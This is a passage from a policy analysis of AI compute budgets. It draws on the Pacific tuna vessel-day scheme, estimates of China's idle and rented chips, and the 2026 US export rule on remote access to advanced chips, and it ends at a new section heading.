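For 2025, the same tables show 32,745 days in the eight states' zones against a limit of 44,033. They don't show whether the states complied, because SPC may define a day differently from the scheme and some fleets changed how they report searching after 2011. Vessels spent a further 7,209 days, three times the 2001 figure, in archipelagic waters, the seas enclosed by a state's own islands, where the scheme doesn't deduct days from the limit. A computation budget that exempted some data centres, such as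 military or government ones, could similarly leave some computation uncounted.

### The price of a day

The scheme has been a commercial success. Fee revenue grew almost fivefold between 2010 and the 2014 review, and the parties agreed on a minimum price of $5,000 a day, which they largely kept to in 2013. *PNA Tuna Fishing Nations Agree to Keep Vessel Day Managment Scheme* (2016), published in April by the trade outlet Saving Seafood, reported the parties' own claim that revenue had risen by more than 500% in six years.

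The PNA reviewers credited the fee rather than the limit on days. They argued that when one input is limited, owners just invest in others, such as better nets or engines, until the extra costs consume the gain. A fee works like a tax, raising money for the states and giving owners less reason to invest in a race for fish. But high fees also depend on the limit, because companies pay high prices only while days are scarce, as the reviewers acknowledged.

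In their model, the states' revenue also peaked at a total somewhere between 32,000 and 67,000 days, and over most of that range, selling more days would hardly have changed it. The states therefore had a financial reason to cooperate, but no strong financial reason to choose a low total. Governments that auctioned chip-hours might face the same incentives, and the budget that raised the most money could be much larger than one meant to prevent dangerous training runs.

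### Effort creep

Effort creep is a rise in the catch from one unit of fishing effort. If the catch per day grows 2% a year, the same number of days yields 37% more fish after 16 years. The parties anticipated effort creep in 2005. They required a briefing on it at every annual meeting and committed to act if it threatened the fishery, for instance by limiting vessel length, hold size or the use of floating devices that attract tuna.

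Hamer and Teears find no clear sign of creep since the scheme began, although economic theory predicts it under a limit on days and the reviewers expected it. Between 2008 and 2024, vessels in the parties' zones cast their nets slightly less than once per fishing day, with no upward trend. Average catches per cast and per day varied from year to year without a lasting rise. Before that, from 1990 to about 2007, the catch per cast clearly rose around floating objects, as crews switched from natural logs to drifting devices with satellite buoys. It did not rise for free-swimming schools.

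Catches could stay stable despite creep if better equipment made up for a shrinking stock. To test this, the two scientists divided the average daily skipjack catch by the estimated mass of adult skipjack. They found no upward trend in the parties' waters using the 2025 stock assessment, but the 2022 assessment had pointed to a rise of about 2% a year. The result therefore depends on an uncertain estimate of how many fish there are. The PNA Office, which administers the scheme, submitted the paper jointly with the scientists and has an interest in the result, although the scientists publish their indicators and state the weaknesses.

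One proposed explanation is that the scheme itself slowed gains in fishing efficiency, because fees and access rules make it harder for a vessel to follow its floating devices from one state's zone into the next. Nothing similar would slow improvements in software and algorithms, which a budget in H100-hours does not limit. An AI agreement could copy the yearly briefing and lower the budget as efficiency rises, if companies disclosed their output per chip-hour.

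### Where the comparison fails

If vessels take too many tuna in one year, the states can allow fewer days in the next and the stock can recover, so a deduction of 120% is a reasonable remedy. But a developer that overuses its computation to train a model keeps the model and can copy it and run it for years. Deducting chip-hours the following year would slow its next project without undoing the first.

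A thousand days of fishing also do roughly the same harm to tuna stocks whether five vessels or a hundred use them, and no single day can cause a catastrophe. The parties could therefore settle their accounts in the months after the year ended. With computation, thousands of chips can work together on one model, so a national total can stay within its limit while one company uses most of it on a single dangerous training run. Governments worried about such a run would have to stop it before it finished.

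The tuna states also control fishing grounds that fleets can't easily replace. The PNA reviewers estimated that the parties' zones and the patches of high seas between them provided close to 80% of the region's purse-seine catch. Even so, they warned that higher fees would push fleets towards the waters of states outside the scheme. Fleets have to go where the tuna are, but a company can build a data centre in any country with enough electricity and a supply of chips. A computation budget would need to include nearly all of those countries, or control the supply of chips to the rest.

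## Idle and reserved chips: the estimates of China's compute

The Pacific tuna states argued about days that vessels spent at sea without fishing. AI chips can sit idle for a much larger share of the time they are held, and researchers disagree about how large that share is. In April 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk published two estimates of China's computing capacity, one based on counting chips and the other on counting workloads. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but the second was calculated by multiplying the number of chips that China's workloads need by five, on the assumption that only 20% of the fleet is in use.

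### Counting the chips

Aqib Zakaria made the first estimate for ChinaTalk by adding up the chips that Chinese companies own or can use remotely.

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
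| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figures for legal and domestic chips come largely from companies' sales disclosures. For most of the rest, Zakaria ran simulations that drew repeatedly from a range of plausible values for each unknown. Reports of an alleged plot to sell China $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips raised his median estimate for smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. Epoch AI puts smuggling through the end of 2025 at 660,000, which would raise the overall total to about 3 million.

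Zakaria counted every chip, whether or not it was running, and did not subtract chips that had burned out. His total is therefore a stock, like the quantity that an installed-chip cap limits.

Of the total, 1.8 million chips are inside China, and official figures provide a rough check on that number. China's industry ministry put the country's AI computing capacity at 1,882 exaFLOP/s (1 exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s) at 16-bit precision at the end of March 2026, according to 黃's *《駐京專電》工信部：正開展算電協同政策研究和標準制定*. That equals about 1.9 million H100s. By the end of September, the ministry's figure had risen to 2,592 exaFLOP/s, up 146% in a year, according to Xinhua's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026). At the same precision, that would be about 2.6 million H100s, so the April count is already out of date.

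### Counting the work

Nick Corvino made ChinaTalk's second estimate without seeing the first. He started with the work that Chinese AI systems do and calculated how many chips it would take.

1. Serving all of China's inference, from chatbots to surveillance, would keep 237,000 H100s running continuously.
2. Inference chips are in use only about 55% of the time, because operators need spare capacity for busy periods and demand drops overnight. Dividing 237,000 by 0.55 gives 431,000 chips.
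3. Training takes about 298 million H100-hours a year. A training cluster that runs for four months a year at 80% use provides 2,336 hours per chip, so this work needs another 128,000 chips.
4. Together these come to about 559,000, which Corvino treats as the smallest stock that could do the work.
5. Dividing by 20%, his central guess at the share of all China's chips in use at any moment, gives 2.8 million.

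The share assumed in the last step determines the result. Corvino considers shares from 10% to 30% plausible, which give totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. Any share between about 12% and 31% would have put his answer inside Zakaria's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The two estimates were likely to agree, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

ChinaTalk says that a change of one percentage point in the fleet share moves the total by roughly 186,000 chips. This is the average over the range from 10% to 30%, and the effect shrinks as the share rises. Raising the share from 10% to 11% lowers the total by 508,000 chips, from 19% to 20% by 147,000, from 20% to 21% by 133,000, and from 29% to 30% by 64,000.

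More seriously, Corvino counts some idle time twice. He defines the 20% as the share of all purchased chips that are working at a given moment, but he applies it to a figure that already includes idle chips from steps 2 and 3. Training takes 298 million chip-hours a year, equivalent to 34,000 chips running continuously. Adding inference brings the average number working to 271,000. Dividing that by 20% gives a fleet of 1.4 million, which is half the published total and below the bottom of Zakaria's range. If the fleet is 2.8 million, less than 10% of it is working at a given moment.

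The workload figures could also be far too low. Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy* cites an official count of more than 140 trillion tokens a day in China by the end of March 2026. Corvino assumes elsewhere in his estimate that an H100 handles about 0.8 million tokens an hour. As a reader pointed out in ChinaTalk's comments, the official count would then require 7.3 million chips, about 31 times his figure of 237,000 for inference. Much of the gap may come from small models and from input text, which chips process faster than they generate output. But 237,000 chips could serve that many tokens only if each handled about 25 million an hour.

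ChinaTalk presents both estimates as rough. It later put the total at 2.5 to 2.8 million and warned, in *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, that a single figure only partly describes China's compute.

### How busy real fleets are

Published figures for utilisation often measure different things. Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) distinguishes five meanings in use in the Chinese industry:

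- the share of rack space with equipment in it;
- the share of installed equipment that is switched on;
- how heavily the running chips are loaded;
- the share of training time that produces useful progress;
- the share of capacity that earns money.

Guancha describes a centre in western China, planned for about 1,000 chips, where less than half the rack space was full and the installed servers were less than 30% used. Multiplying the two figures gives under 15% of planned capacity. The relevant figure for a computation budget is the 30%, because the empty racks contain no chips. A shortage of chips can also leave racks empty. According to World Journal's *中國資料中心容量世界第二 僅次美國*, Goldman Sachs found that Chinese customers were slow to fill new data centres partly because both domestic and imported chips were scarce.

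The closest thing to a national measurement comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026) reports CAICT's finding that Chinese AI computing centres supplied about 3.8 billion card-hours in 2025 and customers used 1.4 billion, or 37%. A card-hour is one chip available for an hour, regardless of the chip's speed. The article also cites an estimate of about 30% from a research institute of the server maker Inspur.

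CAICT's figure probably leaves out most of the country's chips. Running 434,000 cards for a year would provide 3.8 billion card-hours, but ChinaTalk's legal and domestic categories total more than four million physical chips. Many of those arrived during 2025 or were slow models, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. The 37% may describe centres that sell computing time better than the private fleets of large technology companies.

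Those companies report the opposite problem. 赛格大道 reports that Alibaba's chief executive told investors almost no card in its cloud servers was idle. He had a commercial reason to emphasise demand, and a reserved card may not be computing anything. But Guancha also describes high-end capacity at Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Huawei as tight. In *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, Liang (2026) blames the idle lower-end capacity on incompatible software, poor scheduling and a mismatch between supply and demand.

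Usage also varies among local centres. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) says that usage differs widely and singles out centres led by local governments as needing improvement. But it reports use above 80% at a centre in Ningbo, and a fill rate above 80% at a county-level centre in Lichuan within three months of opening. CAICT chose these as success stories, so they are not typical, but they show that a national average is a poor guide to any one owner's usage.

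Export controls may have increased the number of idle chips. TrendForce's *China's AI Compute Dilemma* (2025) cites a report that Chinese companies and local governments stockpiled Nvidia chips in response to US restrictions, and that many advanced chips sat unused in data centres. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) also describes stockpiling and calls China's allocation of AI chips to companies inefficient.

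### Four kinds of idle chip

ChinaTalk's 20% figure combines chips in transit, new clusters that are not fully running, training clusters between jobs, and reserves for future demand. An agreement would have to treat these separately. The table shows how four kinds of idle chip would count under each type of limit. The last column shows whose allowance the chip would use up under a budget of hours held. An installed-chip cap would count the chip against its owner or the state where it is located.

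| State of the chip | Installed-chip cap | Budget of hours held | Budget of hours busy | Who pays for hours held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In storage | Counts if the cap covers possession | Counts unless exempt | Does not count | Owner |
| Powered but unassigned | Counts | Counts | Does not count | Owner or cloud company |
| Reserved but unused | Counts | Counts | Does not count | Customer with the reservation |
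| Assigned but waiting | Counts | Counts | Depends on when the job starts | Customer whose job has the chip |

A cap on "installed" chips could reasonably exclude chips in a warehouse, since they cannot compute anything until someone installs them. A state could then build up a reserve of any size without breaking the cap. A cap on all chips in a state's possession prevents this, but it also counts spare parts and new chips waiting for a building or a power connection.

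Chips that are powered but unassigned are the easiest idle chips to repurpose, and a cloud company can rent them out within minutes. A reserved chip may be just as inactive, but the company has promised it to one customer and generally can't sell the time to anyone else. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* quotes a Shanghai executive, Zheng Zheng, who wants the industry to report separate rates for installation, allocation and effective use.

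An assigned chip may be waiting for one of two reasons. The first is that its job hasn't started. If a job needs 1,000 chips and only 900 are free, the scheduling software may hold those 900 until another 100 become free. If that takes six hours, the job has tied up 5,400 chip-hours before doing any work. The second is that the chip needs data or results from other chips in the middle of a job. This kind of waiting lowers the chip's efficiency but not its occupancy.

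The simplest rule for a budget of busy hours would be to count the time from when the scheduler locks a chip until it releases it. The scheduler's log would then cover both kinds of waiting. An inspector who relied on power use alone might record many of these hours as idle. Under this rule, ChinaTalk's 55% understates the occupancy of inference chips, because Corvino includes time spent waiting for memory in the other 45%.

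### Converting a cap of 50,000 chips

A cap of 50,000 H100s converts into 438 million H100-hours held a year. To convert it into a budget of busy hours, the drafters have to assume an occupancy, and states whose usual occupancy differs from it will be able to hold more or fewer chips than the cap allowed. The table shows how many chips a state could hold at its usual occupancy without exceeding each budget.

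| Occupancy assumed in the conversion | Budget of busy hours | Chips at 20% occupancy | Chips at 80% occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 438 million | 250,000 | 62,500 |
| 50% | 219 million | 125,000 | 31,250 |
| 20% | 87.6 million | 50,000 | 12,500 |

A state with 50,000 chips at 20% occupancy uses 87.6 million chip-hours a year. If its cap were converted at full occupancy, its budget would be five times that amount, and it could buy another 200,000 chips and still run them all at 20%. If it saved the whole budget for one project and ran all 250,000 chips at full occupancy, it would use up the year's budget in 73 days. At 40% efficiency, that would provide 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4. Under the original cap, the same computation would take 50,000 chips a full year at full occupancy.

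Converting at 20% avoids this but penalises states that use their chips well. A state that keeps 50,000 chips busy 80% of the time needs 350 million chip-hours a year. A 20% conversion would give it 87.6 million, so it would have to leave three-quarters of its chips unused or run all of them only 20% of the time. Basing each state's budget on its own past occupancy would be no fairer, since the state that had wasted the most capacity would get the least.

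ChinaTalk's estimates raise the same problem on a larger scale. A fleet of 2.8 million H100s could supply about 24.5 billion chip-hours a year, but the workloads Corvino estimates fill only about 2.4 billion. A budget equal to all of those chip-hours, or a cap at the present number of chips, would let China do about ten times as much computation without adding a chip. Only a budget of busy chip-hours set near current use would prevent that growth, and to set one the parties would first need to know how much China uses now.

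One compromise is to count each idle hour as a fraction of a busy one. If the fraction were a quarter, 50,000 chips at 20% occupancy would use 175 million hours of allowance, and the same chips at 80% would use 372 million. With a budget of 438 million, the state at 20% occupancy could hold 125,000 chips instead of 250,000. This would allow for ordinary slack while making a very large reserve use up much of the budget, although inspectors would again have to tell idle chips from busy ones. The parties could also keep the installed-chip cap alongside a budget of busy hours, which would limit the reserve directly.

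### Charging for reservations or for use

CAICT surveyed Chinese cloud providers and found that they usually price pretraining by the server-month, and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and inference by the card-hour. Contracts for large training jobs therefore state how much capacity the customer has reserved. For example, a customer that rents 1,000 servers with eight H100s each for 30 days has reserved 5.76 million H100-hours. If its jobs occupy the chips 70% of the time, it has used only about 4 million.

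If only use counted against the allowance, a company could hold idle chips without using any of it. The company could reserve far more chips than it needed, either to keep them from competitors or to have them ready for a large run. It would still pay rent, but a wealthy company or a government might accept that cost. If chips counted from the start of a reservation, hoarding them would use up allowance as well as money.

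The disadvantage is that some services need idle capacity to work properly. At ChinaTalk's figure of 55% utilization, an inference service would use 1.8 hours of allowance for each busy hour. Zheng points out that capacity in China is tight at peak times and idle at others, with no off-peak discount to even out demand. Training clusters would use even more allowance per busy hour if their owners kept them for training alone. The 128,000 training chips in Corvino's estimate provide 1.12 billion chip-hours a year but do only 298 million chip-hours of training, so each useful hour would use 3.8 hours of allowance. Owners would have a strong reason to use these clusters for inference between training runs, which Corvino says already happens.

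Failed jobs should count in full under either system. A training run that crashes or produces a poor model has still used the chips, and its developer may have saved a usable earlier version. If the rules refunded failed runs, developers could label successful experiments as failures. A customer can't use a broken chip, so the provider could return hours lost to hardware faults. It would need to record each fault when it happened, as tuna vessels must support their claims for non-fishing days.

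Resale can cause double counting. Suppose a company reserves 1,000 chips for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, and resells 60% of that time. If the whole reservation counts against the seller's allowance and the 432,000 resold hours also count against the buyer's, the total is 1.15 million chip-hours for 720,000 chip-hours of capacity. The resold hours should count only against the buyer's allowance, leaving 288,000 to count against the seller's. Charging for use avoids the problem, because each job counts only against the allowance of the company running it.

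China is trying to make such resale easier. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* describes a plan to link underused centres and sell their spare capacity. 黃 reports that the industry ministry is exploring "computing banks" and "computing supermarkets". According to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*, a national platform already monitors 1,129 computing facilities. But it can schedule only 110,000 petaFLOP/s, about 7% of the country's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If resale raised occupancy across the country, an installed-chip cap would not limit the extra computation.

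For large training clusters, the better default is to count all the chip-hours a customer reserves against its compute budget, whether or not it uses them. For on-demand customers, only the chip-hours they use could count, and any that nobody has reserved or used could count against the cloud company's budget. Each chip-hour would then count against exactly one budget, and the total would equal the chip-hours held, which inspectors could check against a count of chips.

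### Sealed storage in the Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran offers a precedent for discounting idle capacity. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and their number and type determine how fast a country can enrich it. Iran agreed to cut its IR-1 centrifuges, its basic model, from nearly 20,000 to 6,100, with 5,060 still operating, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. Iran could keep the surplus machines. They went into storage at the Natanz site under continuous monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and Iran could take them out to replace failed or damaged ones, according to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*.

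A computation budget could use the same arrangement. A chip would stop counting against its owner's budget on the day inspectors sealed it in storage and start counting again on the day it came out. Sealing 10,000 of an owner's 50,000 chips for half a year would save 43.8 million H100-hours, a tenth of the annual budget. This would suit chips that an owner didn't need for months, but it would not help an inference service whose chips are idle only at night. Owners might also prefer to sell surplus chips, since stored chips lose value as newer ones come out.

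Iran kept the ability to expand, and the monitoring depended on its continued consent. In June 2022, after the United States had left the deal, the IAEA removed all the surveillance equipment it had installed under the agreement, at Iran's request (IAEA 2023). By early 2025 Iran had about 20,600 centrifuges of all types installed, although many of the advanced ones were not enriching uranium, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report*. Similarly, a state that ended inspections could return sealed chips to service. Storing the chips away from their servers and network equipment would give other governments more warning than switching them off in place.

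## The 2026 US rule on renting chips abroad

More than a third of the computing capacity in ChinaTalk's April count was outside China, and Chinese companies used it remotely. US export controls stopped those companies from buying the most advanced chips but appeared to let them rent the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted these rentals with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that also rescinded the country caps. Suppliers now need a licence when a data centre outside the United States gives companies from China and other listed countries access to chips totalling more than 12 million TPP, about 758 H100s.

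The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it applies while the Bureau collects comments. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for comments and suggests that companies comment on the threshold, so the threshold could change.

### Who needs a licence

The listed countries are Macau and 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule covers any company that has its headquarters in one of them, or whose ultimate parent does.

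A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre gives or will give covered companies access above the threshold. Awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the Bureau also expects suppliers to find out how a data centre checks its customers. If the data centre can't or won't say, the Bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

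Data centre operators can also need a licence. If an operator installs chips for a Japanese customer and later rents them to a Chinese one, the Bureau treats the change of use as a new transfer, even though the chips haven't moved. Jones Day notes that a licence is also necessary for indirect access, where someone else uses the chips to train or supply models for a covered company.

The Bureau reviews applications case by case, so the threshold is not a cap. A Chinese company could rent 50,000 H100s with a licence. The rule doesn't cover chips inside the United States, because they have never been exported, so the company could still rent chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects officials to clarify this point.

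The Bureau added a separate control on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers likely places for smuggling. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips there for any use, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. For these exempt shipments, suppliers must report the quantity, TPP, destination and known users every month, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). These reports would help inspectors count installed chips but don't record how many hours each user runs them.

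### What counts towards 12 million TPP

The Bureau's measure, "aggregate TPP", is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. According to National Law Review, a group exceeds the threshold with 758 Nvidia H100s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s.

These three groups do not have the same capacity for 16-bit training. National Law Review puts the B300's TPP at about 54,000, or 3.4 times the H100's, presumably because of its speed with very short numbers. At 16 bits the B300 is only about 2.3 times as fast, so 223 B300s match about 507 H100s. A company that trains at 16 bits can therefore rent a third less capacity without a licence if it chooses B300s instead of H100s.

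The Bureau adds together "linked data centers", so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a cluster among several buildings. Data centers are linked if a physical or digital network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, points out that common ownership alone does not link two sites.

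Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s at each of 20 unconnected data centres. It has 14,000 chips in total, but no data centre exceeds the threshold. It could use them all to serve customers, since each site can run its own copies of a model. Training a single model across the sites without a licence would be harder, because they would have to exchange data constantly and so would probably count as linked.

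AnJie Broad finds that the text also leaves open whether the threshold applies to each covered customer or to all of them together. If ten Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s at one data centre, each has about 7.9 million TPP, but together they have 79 million. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the threshold in terms of what covered "companies" receive, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to a single company. Counting customers separately would be enough to catch one large training run, but a combined count would come closer to limiting China's total use, although only within each group of linked data centres.

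### A rate without a stated period

TPP measures a peak rate, so the threshold applies to the capacity a data centre makes available, not the computation its customers do. National Law Review, WilmerHale and Morrison Foerster describe the threshold without giving a period over which access is added up. It is unclear whether the rule's definitions or the Bureau's guidance of 1 December 2026 set one. The Bureau did set a limit on TPP per calendar year in its 2025 exception for small purchases.

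The most natural reading is that the threshold applies at every moment. On that reading, a covered company could have 758 H100s, give or take one, indefinitely. Over a year, 758 H100s provide 6.6 million H100-hours, or about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% efficiency. At that rate, pretraining the Apertus model would take under nine months, and reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than ten years.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s provides the same 6.6 million H100-hours in 66 hours. As the table shows, the need for a licence depends little on the amount of computation.

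| Rental by a Chinese company | H100-hours | FLOP at 40% efficiency | Licence needed if the threshold applies at every moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 H100s for a year | 6.57 million | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 800 H100s for a day | 19,200 | 2.7 × 10²² | Yes |
| 100,000 H100s for 66 hours | 6.6 million | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | Yes |

The year-long rental provides over 340 times as much computation as the day-long one, yet only the day-long one needs a licence. If the Bureau had instead set a budget of 6.64 million H100-hours a year, all three rentals would fit within it, including the brief use of 100,000 chips. A rate threshold is therefore better than a budget at catching short rentals of very large clusters, but worse at catching long rentals of small ones.

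Averaging use over time would turn the threshold into a budget. Suppose a data centre lets a Chinese company use 10,000 H100s for one hour a day. The company has 13 times the permitted capacity during that hour, but its average over the day is 417 H100s, which is below the threshold. If officials averaged over a year, the company could use 100,000 H100s for 66 hours and none for the rest of the year. A shorter averaging period would bring the threshold closer to a ceiling on the rate of computation.

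Officials could also add up every chip a company has ever had access to, as they would have done with licensed chips under the 2025 caps. A company that rented 400 H100s in spring, returned them, and rented 400 others in autumn would then exceed the threshold, although it never had more than 400 at once. Because the count would have no end date, almost any regular customer would eventually exceed the threshold.

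### The 50% test

The Bureau has also reinterpreted an older control. Since October 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any country if the chips are "for" a company headquartered in China or another listed country. Many companies assumed this referred to buyers. According to WilmerHale, the Bureau now says the control also covers a data centre's main remote customer, meaning one that uses "greater than 50 percent of total compute" there.

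This test depends on the customer's share of the data centre, whatever the centre's size. A Chinese company that uses 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s is below the new threshold but fails the 50% test. If it uses 40,000 out of 100,000, it passes the 50% test, though it has almost 53 times the capacity that the new threshold allows. An operator could avoid the older control by expanding the data centre, which may be why the Bureau added a fixed threshold.

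A share of "total compute" also has to be measured over some period. Suppose a data centre rents all its chips to a Chinese company from January to March and to European companies for the rest of the year. The Chinese company's share is 100% for the first quarter but only about 25% for the year. The Bureau's phrase does not specify which period to use.

The phrase also leaves unclear whether idle chips count. If a Chinese company reserves 4,000 of 10,000 H100s all year, it holds 40% of the chip-hours. But if it keeps its chips busy 90% of the time and other customers keep the remaining 6,000 busy only 30% of the time, it accounts for 67% of the busy hours.

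A supplier has to apply the 50% test before it ships the chips, so the most practical measure is reserved capacity, which the data centre can show in its contracts. A month would be a reasonable period to measure over. An hour is too short, because a customer could become the main user overnight while other customers were asleep. A year is too long, because one company could use a whole data centre for almost six months and still pass. But even over a month, a company that rented every chip for 66 hours would have a share of only about 9%. Such a rental would pass the test unless the period were very short, so the test does not replace a limit on capacity.

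### Counting by headquarters

Under the 2025 country caps, chips that a Chinese company rented in Malaysia would have counted towards Malaysia's total. The new threshold depends instead on where the renter is headquartered. For example, if a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary rents 5,000 H100s in Malaysia, the access counts as Chinese. A computation budget with the same rule would count 43.8 million H100-hours a year against China's budget and none against Malaysia's.

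AnJie Broad says that a company's place of registration and the nationality of its founders or staff do not decide the question, but the Bureau expects data centres to check for direct or indirect ownership and control as well as headquarters. According to National Law Review, the Bureau wants to prevent companies from escaping the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Under a national budget, companies would have a similar reason to move their headquarters if their home state was running out of chip-hours.

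A licensing rule only has to determine whether a company is covered, but a budget has to assign each chip-hour to exactly one state. Suppose a company has its headquarters in Russia and its ultimate parent is in China. Either location means it needs a licence, but under a budget both states might have to count its hours. Assigning the hours only to the state where the ultimate parent has its headquarters would solve this. Contract work needs a separate rule. If a Singaporean company trains a model for a Chinese client, the hours could count against China's budget, since the client receives the model.

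### Recommender systems and existing rentals

The new control requires no licence if covered companies use the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that chooses which videos or products to show a user. WilmerHale quotes the definition, which covers only systems "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. Companies must file a report with the Bureau to use the exception.

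The exception could cover many chips. ChinaTalk reports that DayOne, which operates the two largest sites for Chinese tenants in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, which ChinaTalk says is probably ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The same chips can recommend videos and train language models, so inspectors would need job records or measurements to confirm that a customer used them only to recommend videos. If a cluster of 100,000 H100s broke the condition for less than three days, it could do as much computation in that time as 758 H100s do in a year.

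Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to covered companies have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. AnJie Broad calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027 and says operators must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau doesn't define "significant" here, although the term probably refers to the 12 million TPP threshold.

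The 90 days are long enough for a large training run. If a data centre let a Chinese company use 100,000 H100s for the whole period, the company would have 216 million H100-hours, or about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% efficiency. This is more than 32 times what 758 H100s provide in a year. The operator might still break the older control if the company used more than half of the data centre's computing power.

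### How much computing power China rents

Recent estimates put China's rented capacity at around a million H100s but differ on its total capacity, and therefore on the share that is rented. One estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. ServerNews reports it, citing the South China Morning Post.

| Estimate | Rented abroad, in H100s | China's total, in H100s | Rented share |
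|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 million | 2.8 million | 36% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 million | About 6 million, implied by the share | About 20% |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 1 million | 4.6 million | 22% |
| Institute for Progress, forecast for end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 32% |

ChinaTalk's rented share fell mainly because its new model gives a much larger total. Its figure of 1.2 million covers rented chips in clusters suitable for training the most advanced models, where it puts the rented share at a third. ChinaTalk warns that its numbers are illustrative. It also counts 0.7 million H100-equivalents added between January and October at sites in Johor and nearby Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese. If those are part of the 1.2 million, China was renting only about half a million at the start of the year, which suggests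 that the April estimate may have been too high.

The Institute for Progress expects rented capacity to almost triple by the end of 2027. It was calling for tighter limits on rentals when it published the forecast, so the figure probably doesn't account for the new rule.

All these figures describe capacity, not use. If 1.2 million H100s were available all year, they would provide 10.5 billion chip-hours, but nobody has published how many of those hours Chinese companies use. The threshold is so low compared with the total that, to rent 1.2 million H100s without any data centre exceeding it, Chinese companies would have to spread them over nearly 1,600 unlinked sites. At present, about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is in three Johor data centres.

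### The case for the rule

The Bureau argues that a company can do the same harm with a rented chip as with one it owns. It mentions cyber-espionage and disinformation in addition to the weapons it cited in 2023. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it closed a gap that China had exploited for years.

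ChinaTalk argues that rented chips matter more than their share of the total suggests, because they are in larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. It cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that four Chinese developers had trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chinese companies can get those chips only by renting or smuggling them.

ChinaTalk also modelled how long the rule would delay the growth of China's computing capacity in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. It estimated a delay by the end of 2028 of slightly more than a month for every 10% of rented capacity that the rule stops, or over five months if the rule stops half. These figures measure the delay in installed capacity, and Chinese companies could make up some of the lost computation by running their remaining chips for more hours. ChinaTalk also expects a shorter delay in the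 abilities of Chinese AI models than in capacity, because Chinese developers can learn from American models or steal them.

### Legal authority and enforcement

The strongest legal objection is that the Bureau previously told companies that renting out computing power was a service outside the export regulations, because the provider sends the user no hardware, software or technology. WilmerHale adds that the Bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have extended its powers to cloud computing. Congress has not passed it. The Bureau now relies on its power over the chips themselves and treats a change in who uses them as a transfer. That argument is easier to defend for a new shipment than for chips installed years ago.

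The Bureau's reading of the 2023 control is even more contentious, because it implies that some companies have been breaking the law for three years without knowing it. The Bureau advises them to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's claims about past rentals "contestable".

Enforcement is also in doubt. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. The Commerce Department, BIS's parent agency, still has to enforce the rule. ChinaTalk questions whether the department will, and says the largest unknown in its own model is how much Chinese renting the rule stops.

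Some chips already reach Chinese companies through intermediaries. US authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. A supplier can check who owns a data centre's customers before it ships the chips, but it can't easily see who is using them two years later. If it ships without a licence, it must warn the recipient that a later change of use may require one.

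## Renting a very large cluster for one training run

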